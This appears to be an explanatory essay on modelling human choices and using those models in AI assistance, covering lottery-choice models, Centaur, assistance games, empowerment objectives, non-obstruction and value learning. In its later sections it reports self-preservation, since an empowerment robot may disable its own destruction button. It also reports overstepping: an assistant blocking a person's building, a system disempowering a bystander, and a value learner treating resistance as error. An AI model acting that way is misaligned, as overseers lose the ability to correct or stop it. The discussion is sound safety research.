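Researchers have more data on how people choose between lotteries than on how they cross kitchens. A typical problem offers a choice between an 80% chance of 4 points (otherwise nothing) and 3 points for certain. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account, gives each prize a utility, weights it by its probability and predicts that people choose the option with the higher total. Prospect theory also allows for people misjudging probabilities, for instance by giving too much weight to small ones. The counterpart of behaviour cloning is a machine-learning program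 trained to predict, from the prizes and probabilities, how often people choose each option.

With lotteries, nearly everybody wants more points, and the theories differ mainly in how people pursue that goal. This makes lotteries a good test of the planner.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports an open competition to predict such choices. Entrants could train their models on 210 problems and then had to predict how often people chose each option in 60 new ones. The organisers scored each model by its "equivalent number of observations", which is the crossing point from the kitchen calculation. A score of 20 means that the average choice of about 20 people facing the same problem predicts the next person's choice as well as the model does.

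| Entry | Rank out of 20 | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning plus psychological theory | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best entry with theory alone | 2 | 22.7 |
| Machine learning without theory | 16 | 15.2 |

With 210 problems to learn from, adding the theory to machine learning improved predictions much more than adding machine learning to the theory. The difference between the top two entries was not statistically significant.

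Both relied on a theory called BEAST, short for "best estimate and sampling tools". *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) describes BEAST as simulating many people who each compare two options by adding up the difference in expected value, the difference in a few outcomes they imagine, and random noise. When imagining outcomes, the simulated people may draw them with the true probabilities, treat all of them as equally likely, think of the worst one, or consider only whether they would gain or lose.

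In the example above, the gamble has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points, so someone who compared only expected values would always choose it over the certain 3. If each person also imagines one outcome, and there is no noise, someone who imagines winning 4 scores the gamble at 0.2 + (4 − 3) = 1.2 relative to the certain points and takes it. Someone who imagines winning nothing scores it at 0.2 + (0 − 3) = −2.8 and takes the certain points. So 80% of people who imagine outcomes with their true probabilities would choose the gamble, as would 50% of those who treat both outcomes as equally likely and none of those who think only of the worst outcome.

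Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST with prospect theory on 48 problems of the kind for which psychologists developed prospect theory. BEAST scored 15.2. Prospect theory scored 7.2 in a version that allowed for random errors and 0.97 in a version that did not, which is about as good as predicting a person's choice by copying one other person's. Using the theories' predictions as inputs to a machine-learning program helped in every case, but it raised prospect theory only to 7.6, a much smaller improvement than switching to BEAST.

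### What happens with more data?

The competition's 210 problems may have been too few to show what machine learning can do. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) argued that people's choices are so noisy that standard methods need very large samples. They collected more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 problems. They proposed using psychological theory as a starting point for machine learning, so that the data only have to correct the theory's mistakes.

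A dataset of this size lets researchers search for new theories as well as test old ones. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes how Joshua Peterson and colleagues used machine learning to systematically explore the space of possible theories of choice. A few hundred problems would be far too few for such a search.

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) reports over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games, where each player's payoff depended on what the other did. A neural network, a flexible type of model, was trained on these decisions and predicted them better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. The researchers then modified the network to produce a behavioural model that people can interpret.

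A good theory can help even when there is plenty of data. The 2025 version of *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* tests the competition's winner, now called BEAST-GB, on two large datasets of lottery choices. BEAST-GB predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and than dozens of psychological models. These studies compare theory with machine learning rather than goals with policies, but the two comparisons have the same structure. A theory restricts which behaviour a model treats as plausible, which helps most when there is little data or when the theory is nearly right.

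### When the lotteries change

A model that predicts well in one experiment may do badly in the next. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) measured this with 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. The participants had stated how much guaranteed money they considered as good as a given lottery. The paper compared expected utility theory, which has one adjustable number, and prospect theory, which has four, with two machine-learning methods. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

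Within a single group, machine learning predicted better than expected utility theory and prospect theory. Each of the two machine learning methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, though usually not by much. Prospect theory's average error was 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility theory's was 21% larger.

Then they fitted each model to one group and tested it on another. To make the errors comparable, they divided each by the lowest error that any model achieved when fitted directly to the new group. In the best 5% of cases, prospect theory and the random forest both came within about 2% of that lowest error. In the worst 5%, prospect theory's error was at least 2.6 times the lowest, and the random forest's was at least 6.4 times the lowest.

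The random forest fell behind the theories when the lotteries were new, but it transferred to new people just as well. The researchers tested this with data from 30 countries, where almost all the groups had considered the same 27 lotteries. If the random forest had fallen behind because it had learned the peculiarities of one group of people, it should have done badly here too, but the errors of all the methods were about equally large.

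Andrews and colleagues give an example in which someone says that an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing is worth 3 dollars to her. Expected utility theory and a decision tree can both fit this answer perfectly. She then considers a lottery that pays 20 dollars with probability 0.1 and otherwise 10. The decision tree was fitted to only one answer, so it predicts 3 dollars again, which is absurd because she is certain to win at least 10. Expected utility theory predicts just under 11 dollars, because it fits an attitude to risk to her first answer and applies it to every lottery.

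The theories' advantage was greatest when the lotteries in the training data varied little. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities differed. After training on one of these groups, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times after training on any other group. Training on three groups at once also narrowed the gap.

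For the robot in the kitchen, this suggests that a habit table learned from one family could work about as well as a goal-based model when another family moves in and doesn't move the furniture. But the evidence comes from lotteries and may not apply to kitchens.

The problem remains with large datasets, because they can have their own peculiarities. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* examines this risk in theories that machines learned from data on risky choices.

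### A language model trained on 160 experiments

If machine learning fails when the training data are too narrow, one remedy is to train on a much wider range of data. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wrote out 160 psychology experiments in plain English, along with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices. The resulting model, Centaur, is a learned policy that takes the description of an experiment and everything a participant has done so far, and returns the probability of each possible response.

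The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments, such as prospect theory for lotteries. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where they were compared. The researchers also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in the training data. The table converts the models' scores into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the response a person made.

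| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Familiar kind of task, three options | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

In the last row, the flexible model coped with a change in the task, while the specialised model did little better than guessing, which would score 0.33. This seems to contradict Andrews and colleagues, but Centaur's training data was far more varied than a single group's lotteries. It included experiments with two options and with more than three, so an experiment with three was similar to those it had been trained on. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on logical reasoning, which they had excluded from the training data. It again did better than Llama, but they had no psychological model to compare it with.

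Even without any training on these choices, Llama predicted new participants' behaviour nearly as well as models that specialists had designed for each experiment. Its training data included a vast amount of text by and about people, possibly including papers on some of the same experiments.

Critics question what Centaur's scores mean. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that nobody can interpret the performance of such a model without carefully examining its training data. This matters for the tests on new experiments, since a "new" experiment may only tell a different story about a choice already in the training data. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Pirolli and his co-authors object that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind, towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition".

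Their objection is less serious for a forecaster than for a psychologist. A robot that has to keep out of people's way, for example, needs to predict what they will do but not explain why. The objection becomes serious in situations unlike any in the training data. A theory of why people choose as they do gives some reason to expect its predictions to hold in those situations, whereas confidence in Centaur rests on its record in earlier tests.

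The two kinds of model can also improve each other. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes a method in which researchers keep revising a simple, readable model of a task until it predicts people nearly as well as Centaur does. Centaur's accuracy indicates how much of the behaviour is predictable, and the readable model helps explain it.

### Starting from habits and planning the changes

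BEAST-GB starts with a theory and uses data to correct it. A robot could also do the reverse, by starting with a policy learned from people's behaviour and using a planner to adjust it. One formula for this is

P(a | s) ∝ habit(a | s) × exp(β Q(s, a)),

where habit(a | s) is the probability in the habit table and Q(s, a) is the value of the action for the person's goal. If β is 0, the forecast is the habit table. If the habit table gives every action the same probability, the forecast is the ordinary Boltzmann formula. In between, the formula describes somebody who seeks high value but pays a penalty for departing from her habits.

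Suppose the woman in the kitchen takes the right-hand route to the coffee on 90% of mornings, although it is worth 4 and the left-hand route is worth 6. One morning a chair adds five steps to the right-hand route and lowers its value to −1. With β = 0.5, the forecasts are as follows.

| Predictor | Chance of right, usual morning | Chance of right, chair in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Habit table | 0.90 | 0.90 |
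| Boltzmann formula | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Both combined | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The combined forecast takes into account both the chair, which the habit table leaves out, and what the robot has learned about her mornings, which the Boltzmann formula leaves out. It is less accurate than the habit table on a usual morning, partly because it counts her opinion of the two routes twice, since her habits already reflect it. The robot could avoid this by using only the change in each route's value since it recorded her habits. The forecast would then be 0.90 on a usual morning and 0.42 with the chair in the way.

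The hybrid needs recordings of people, a list of goals, a planner and a suitable value of β, which is more than either method needs alone. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that hybrids could rely on assumptions about people's goals while data are scarce and become more flexible as data accumulate.

### What decides the winner?

The amount of data and the change of setting explain most of these results, but the effect of each depends on the other. Ten million choices helped Centaur because they came from 160 different experiments, while data from ten million mornings in one kitchen would cover far fewer kinds of situation. Before deciding whether there is enough data to learn a policy, a designer needs to know how many different situations the data cover and how closely they resemble those the robot will meet.

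The remaining factor is how deliberate the behaviour is. ROTE's results differed between tasks in ways that aren't visible in its overall scores. It predicted repetitive behaviour, such as going up when possible and otherwise down, better than the human predictors did. The human predictors were better when the player was moving all the pink blocks to a corner, which takes a different series of steps in every game. An exception to this pattern was patrolling the grid clockwise, a routine that the human predictors also predicted better.

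The form of the programs also affected accuracy. Jha and colleagues forced the language model to write each program as a fixed set of stages with rules for moving between them. This did not reduce accuracy for the scripted programs, which worked that way, but accuracy fell sharply for the household agents, which pursued goals in homes they could only partly see. The researchers suggest that inverse planning may suit such cases better.

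People can differ in this respect even when they face the same task. In one experiment that Binz and colleagues used, a player repeatedly chooses one of two spaceships and looks for treasure on the planet where it lands. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally goes to the other. Suppose a player takes the first ship, lands on the second ship's planet by chance and finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever paid off will take the first ship again, while a player who plans will switch to the second, because it usually flies to the planet with the treasure. Some people almost always repeat what paid off, some almost always plan, and some do both. When the researchers had Centaur play the game by itself, its simulated players showed the same variety.

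A robot can therefore put both planning and habit on its list of possibilities and use Bayes' rule to infer which fits each person, rather than assuming the same one for everybody. It learned in much the same way whether the woman in the earlier kitchen example usually went left or right.

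## What can an AI system do with these predictions?

A robot that just has to keep out of a person's way only needs to predict what she will do, but other systems have to decide what to do for her. Alignment researchers have proposed using candidate goals to help someone whose goal is uncertain, to keep people's options open whatever they want, and to learn values that a powerful system could act on. Each use requires something different from the candidate set, and a short list that predicts behaviour well can be dangerous when a system uses it to decide what to protect.

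### Helping someone whose goal is uncertain

Researchers now call the setup in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here a_H is the person's action, a_R is the assistant's action, and θ is the goal, which only the person knows. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), as in the corridor example, the assistant keeps a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities after each of the person's actions.

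The assistant can use these probabilities to decide whether to act or ask. Suppose the robot in the seven-cell corridor could go ahead of the woman and fix a paper jam in the printer. Helping with the right goal is worth 1 and helping with the wrong one is worth −1. Asking reveals her goal but interrupts her, so it is worth 0.8. If p is the probability that her goal is the printer, fixing the jam without asking has an expected value of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.8 only when p is above 0.9. The robot should therefore ask after her first step left, when p is 0.69, but fix the jam without asking after her second, when p has risen to 0.94.

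*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to conversation. Its assistant, REVOIR, decides when to ask a user what a request means. In tests, a program plays the user, and REVOIR's internal model of the user is deliberately made different from that program because no real assistant has an exact model of the person it helps.

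Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10^400. In a version of Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The building site has 11 × 10 × 10 = 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A correct change to the site earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1.

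No program could plan for each of these houses in turn, so a neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each position, which takes only 11,000 numbers. It also predicts the person's next action. The assistant uses both predictions to simulate the results of its possible moves before it chooses one. The researchers also tried a standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn to infer the goal and act on it at the same time. That assistant built almost nothing, because early in training most of its blocks were wrong and reduced its reward. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

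Training also requires a model of the person for the assistant to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. All eight were given the blueprint, so they differed only in how they pursued a known goal. Two were trained to build as well as possible, one with some randomness that approximates Boltzmann-rational behaviour. Three used behaviour cloning on recordings of five people building 18 houses, nine of them with an expert helper. The other three, called piKL models, searched for good moves but stayed close to a cloned policy, much like the combination of habits and planning in the kitchen. The table shows the first two models, along with the behaviour cloning and piKL models that learned from all the recordings. The prediction error is the cross entropy, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people did.

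| Model of the person | Prediction error, people building alone | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Planning by search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Cloning and search combined (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The planning models predicted people very badly, even though they were given the goal. The cloned model predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated over a long game, and it fell far behind real builders. The combined model predicted almost as well and built at nearly the human pace.

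The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the other models. Assistants trained with the combined models did best overall, even though a different model predicted the next action most accurately. An assistant has to respond well throughout a person's work, and a model whose behaviour gradually departs from a person's trains it on situations that real people would rarely create.

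The chosen assistant also helped real people. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for a network trained to imitate that helper. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone. When the assistant made a wall too tall and the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

AssistanceZero shows that an assistant's candidate set can be enormous if the goals share parts that a network can predict separately. But the network learned from a collection of houses, and the houses in the tests were new to it but came from the same collection. The assistant might be much less help to somebody building a ship. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could learn in a similar way from a large collection of written task descriptions. Somebody would then have to make sure that the collection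 covered what people ask for.

Efficient methods also have limits. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study repeated games in which the person sees something that the assistant has to infer from the person's actions. Their algorithms eventually earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best pair of policies would have earned. The average shortfall from that level shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/4) over T rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. They also prove that guaranteeing a better fraction is computationally intractable. This is a worst-case result, so an assistant in an ordinary kitchen may do better.

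### Keeping options open without guessing the goal

An assistant could also avoid inferring the goal. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) argue that people's goals change and that behaviour doesn't fully reveal them. They propose a robot that forms no belief about what anyone wants and instead tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach many different goals.

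1. List the goals that a person might have. Each goal is a set of states that would satisfy it, such as all the states in which she has coffee.

2. For each goal, model how she would act if she had it. Heitzig and Potham assume a mixture of habit and Boltzmann-rational choice.

3. Compute V, the chance that she would reach that goal, given what the robot and other people do.

4. Add up the results as W = log₂ Σ V^ζ, where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ is a number greater than 1, usually 2.

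If she can reach any of four goals for certain, the sum is 4 and W = log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the information in two yes-or-no choices. If she has only a 50% chance of reaching whichever of the four she chooses, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and W is 0. Two certain goals give 1 bit, so the robot prefers her to have two goals she can certainly reach rather than four she has a 50% chance of reaching.

Much of this is inverse planning without the inference step. The robot still plans for every goal on the list, but it doesn't use Bayes' rule to infer which one the person has, so it doesn't need the observations required for that inference. It still needs a realistic model of how people pursue goals.

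In their experiment, a locked door on a small grid separated a simulated person from a green square. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it had no information about which cell they wanted.

The robot's model of human error affects how many options it offers. If a Boltzmann-rational person chooses from a menu on which each item satisfies a different goal, the best menu length is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1). With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about six items, and W is 1.1 bits. With 20 items, she would make so many mistakes that W would fall to 0.6 bits.

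When several people are involved, the robot combines their scores so that one person's gain can't easily make up for another's loss. With the setting used in the experiment, it tries to minimize the sum of 1/2^W over everyone. If two people have four certain goals each, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. If one has eight and the other two, the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625, so the robot prefers the equal arrangement even though it offers fewer goals in total.

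The robot might also protect itself. Heitzig and Potham's analysis suggests that it would usually let people pause it but would often disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. Heitzig and Potham call for independent experts to look for failures in the whole approach.

### Why a short list becomes dangerous

The robot in the first kitchen example listed the coffee machine, the refrigerator and the sink. If somebody comes in to open the window, a robot that uses this list for forecasting predicts her steps badly. If the robot instead uses the list to measure her power, it has no reason to keep the window clear, and it could increase W by parking in front of the window to make more room around the sink.

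*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) therefore requires every possible state to satisfy at least one goal on the list. Even then, the score depends on how somebody divides up the goals. Suppose the robot can keep either the drinks cupboard or the garden door accessible. If the list has separate goals for coffee, tea, cocoa and water but only one for the garden, the cupboard gives her 2 bits and the door gives her 0. If the list had a single goal called "a drink" instead, the two would be equal. One remedy in the paper's appendix is to make every state its own goal, so that nobody has to choose how to divide them.

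The score also allows trade-offs between goals. If the robot takes away one of the four goals she can achieve with certainty and adds two new ones, W rises from 2 to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, even if she wanted the one she lost. A standard called non-obstruction doesn't allow this exchange. An AI system is non-obstructive for a set of goals if the person can achieve every goal in the set at least as well with the system on as with it off. The comparison uses what she would actually do in each case, so a system that manipulates her into a worse choice also counts as obstructive.

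*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally analyses non-obstruction alongside other standards for keeping people in control. One of these is a form of corrigibility, which requires a system to follow a human overseer's instructions without improperly influencing them. Corrigibility has an advantage when the list of goals may be incomplete, because a person can tell the robot to move away from the window even if no listed goal involves the window.

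Non-obstruction protects only the goals in its set, so a smaller set makes the standard easier to meet but less useful. No useful system could meet it for every conceivable goal. Switching on any AI system obstructs the goal that none ever be switched on, and most people would want a system to obstruct a would-be torturer. Somebody has to decide which goals deserve protection, whereas a forecaster should include any goal that people act on.

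The list can leave out people as well as goals. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learned to increase one user's influence over future states, without inferring the user's goal, in a grid of walls and boxes shared with a bystander. The bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on what the assistant could do and how the researchers defined its objective. A more capable assistant didn't always do more harm. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager until the rest of the team can't find one.

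Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper suggests a compromise with assistance games. The robot weights each goal by a probability, which it updates as it watches the person. It protects all the goals while the weights stay equal, but if nearly all the weight moves to one goal, the robot becomes an ordinary assistant and can again be confidently wrong about what the person wants.

### Learning what people value

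An assistant that fetches coffee needs to know what somebody wants in the next few minutes. A system that designs a city or runs a company for people would need to know much more about what they value. An apparent solution is to find the utility function that best predicts their behaviour and then maximise it.

A utility function that predicts a person's behaviour well may treat that person's mistakes as things they want. If a chess player often loses her queen when she is short of time, adding a small reward for losing it in the last minute would help the function predict her games, but an AI system that maximised this reward would lose queens on purpose.

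Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, isolates this difficulty in what he calls the "easy goal inference problem". The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any series of observations. Christiano considers it wide open, so more data alone won't solve it.

Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a system to imitate that person, although machine learning usually favours the more accurate model. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of the person's errors to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano writes that "the error model isn't an afterthought" and doubts that describing human errors is any easier than describing all of human behaviour. Asking what the brain is optimising would not help either,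 because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success. Simple error models may be good enough for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

Uncertainty about the utility function doesn't solve the problem either. In an assistance game, it gives the robot a reason to ask the human. But Rohin Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning* explains that a system that has used all the available evidence will maximise the probability-weighted average of the remaining utility functions. If it ends up with a probability of 0.7 for U₁ and 0.3 for U₂, it maximises 0.7U₁ + 0.3U₂, which is again a single utility function. If the model of human error was wrong, averaging doesn't correct it. Shah mentions milder optimisation as a way to limit the damage. For example, a system could choose at random from the best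 few per cent of a set of ordinary actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

### Acting on a person's own beliefs

Abram Demski's *Policy Alignment* proposes that a system should do what a person would want it to do, judged by that person's own beliefs. Demski begins by noting that a person's choices depend on probabilities and utilities together, so an observer can't always separate the two, even when the person makes no mistakes.

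Suppose a woman declines to pay 5 for a flood barrier. She may think that a flood has a 1% chance and would cost her 100, or that it has a 10% chance and would cost her 10. Her expected loss is 1 in both cases, so both explain her choice. Suppose an assistant has better data and puts the chance of a flood at 30%. It buys the barrier if it has inferred that a flood would cost her 100, because the expected loss is then 30, but not if it has inferred a cost of 10, which makes the expected loss 3. The assistant can't work out from her past choices which to do. Under policy alignment, it uses her own estimates, which give an expected loss of 1 either way, so it doesn't buy the barrier and doesn't need to know which explanation is right.

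One objection is that the woman may be about to lose her furniture. In the comments on the essay, Shah argues that an AI system that had the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner would disapprove because she didn't know it had them. Demski replies that her beliefs include beliefs about the system. She will want it to act on its forecasts of floods or lotteries if she thinks they are reliable, and if she has good reason to think they aren't, it seems odd to build a system that ignores her.

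Policy alignment matters most when a system is sure a plan is good, people are sure it is bad, and there is no time to find out who is right. A system that maximises people's utility according to its own beliefs would carry out the plan, while one that follows policy alignment would not, provided it can predict that they would object.

Under policy alignment, the system instead has to predict which of its own actions a person would approve, and each candidate has to combine a set of beliefs with a utility function. People's beliefs can be inconsistent, so the system still has to decide which of them to treat as errors. Some of its possible actions may also be too complicated for anyone to judge.

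### Starting from the policy

Some proposals reverse the order and learn how a person behaves before asking what the person wants. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) imagines a system that first learns a general model of the world by predicting its observations. One program then finds the person within that model and estimates that person's policy. Another considers possible utility functions and gives each a weight:

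weight of U = 2^(−length of U in bits) ÷ chance that a random policy would do at least as well by U.

Each extra bit needed to describe a utility function U halves its weight. If the person's policy is so good by U that only one random policy in a thousand would match it, the weight is a thousand times higher. The hope is that mistakes will then be explained by a lack of skill rather than by strange desires. For example, if a chess player loses her queen, it should be simpler to suppose that she wants to win and plays imperfectly than to add a desire to lose queens.

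A system can predict people from less data if it starts with a short list of possible goals, but this approach loses that advantage because the system learns the policy first. The loss may matter little if the system has already learned to predict people for other reasons, as large language models have. In that case, the only reason left to use goals is to work out what the system should do for people.

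The proposal's creators list serious objections to it. The search might find other things in the model that score as more intelligent than a person and have simpler goals, such as chess programs or evolution. A person's behaviour might also fit a simple utility function whose best outcome that person would hate. Nobody yet knows how to find a person, or any other particular computation, inside a neural network that models the world. The ambiguity between planner and reward is also a problem for the method.

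### The cost of a confident mistake

When the woman stopped in the corridor to make a phone call, the robot assigned a probability of 94% to her wanting the printer. A robot that only forecasts her movements would leave the wrong part of the corridor free. One that also assists her would go to fix the printer, losing 1 unit of utility when asking her would have gained 0.8. If the robot had started with a probability of 0.05 that none of its candidate goals was right, the printer's probability would have dropped below 0.9 after a single moment of waiting, and the robot would have asked. Mistakes like this usually do little harm if the person can see them and the assistant treats her reaction as evidence, as the Minecraft assistant did when somebody broke a block. They do more harm when the assistant takes an action that nobody can undo.

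A robot that keeps a person's options open without predicting her goal can still be confidently wrong about what she is able to do. Suppose it offers her a menu of 19 items and assumes that β is 3 when it is really 2. It will calculate that she has 2.4 bits of power, although she actually has 0.7. Heitzig and Potham warn of this kind of "wishful thinking", in which a robot's training leads it to a convenient but inaccurate model of people. The error can also last longer than a bad forecast, which her next step would expose. A robot that never predicts which goal she will pursue may get no such signal, and its own score won't fall if it has blocked a window that isn't on its list.

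Mistakes do the most harm when a system acts on the values it has inferred. A more capable system pursues the wrong utility function more effectively, and people's objections may not stop it. If it is sure that it knows what they want, it can explain their resistance as one more human error. *Policy Alignment* points out that a system which learns values can always resist people in this way. A system that follows policy alignment could still believe that its plan was good, but it would go against people's wishes only if it was wrong about whether they would approve.
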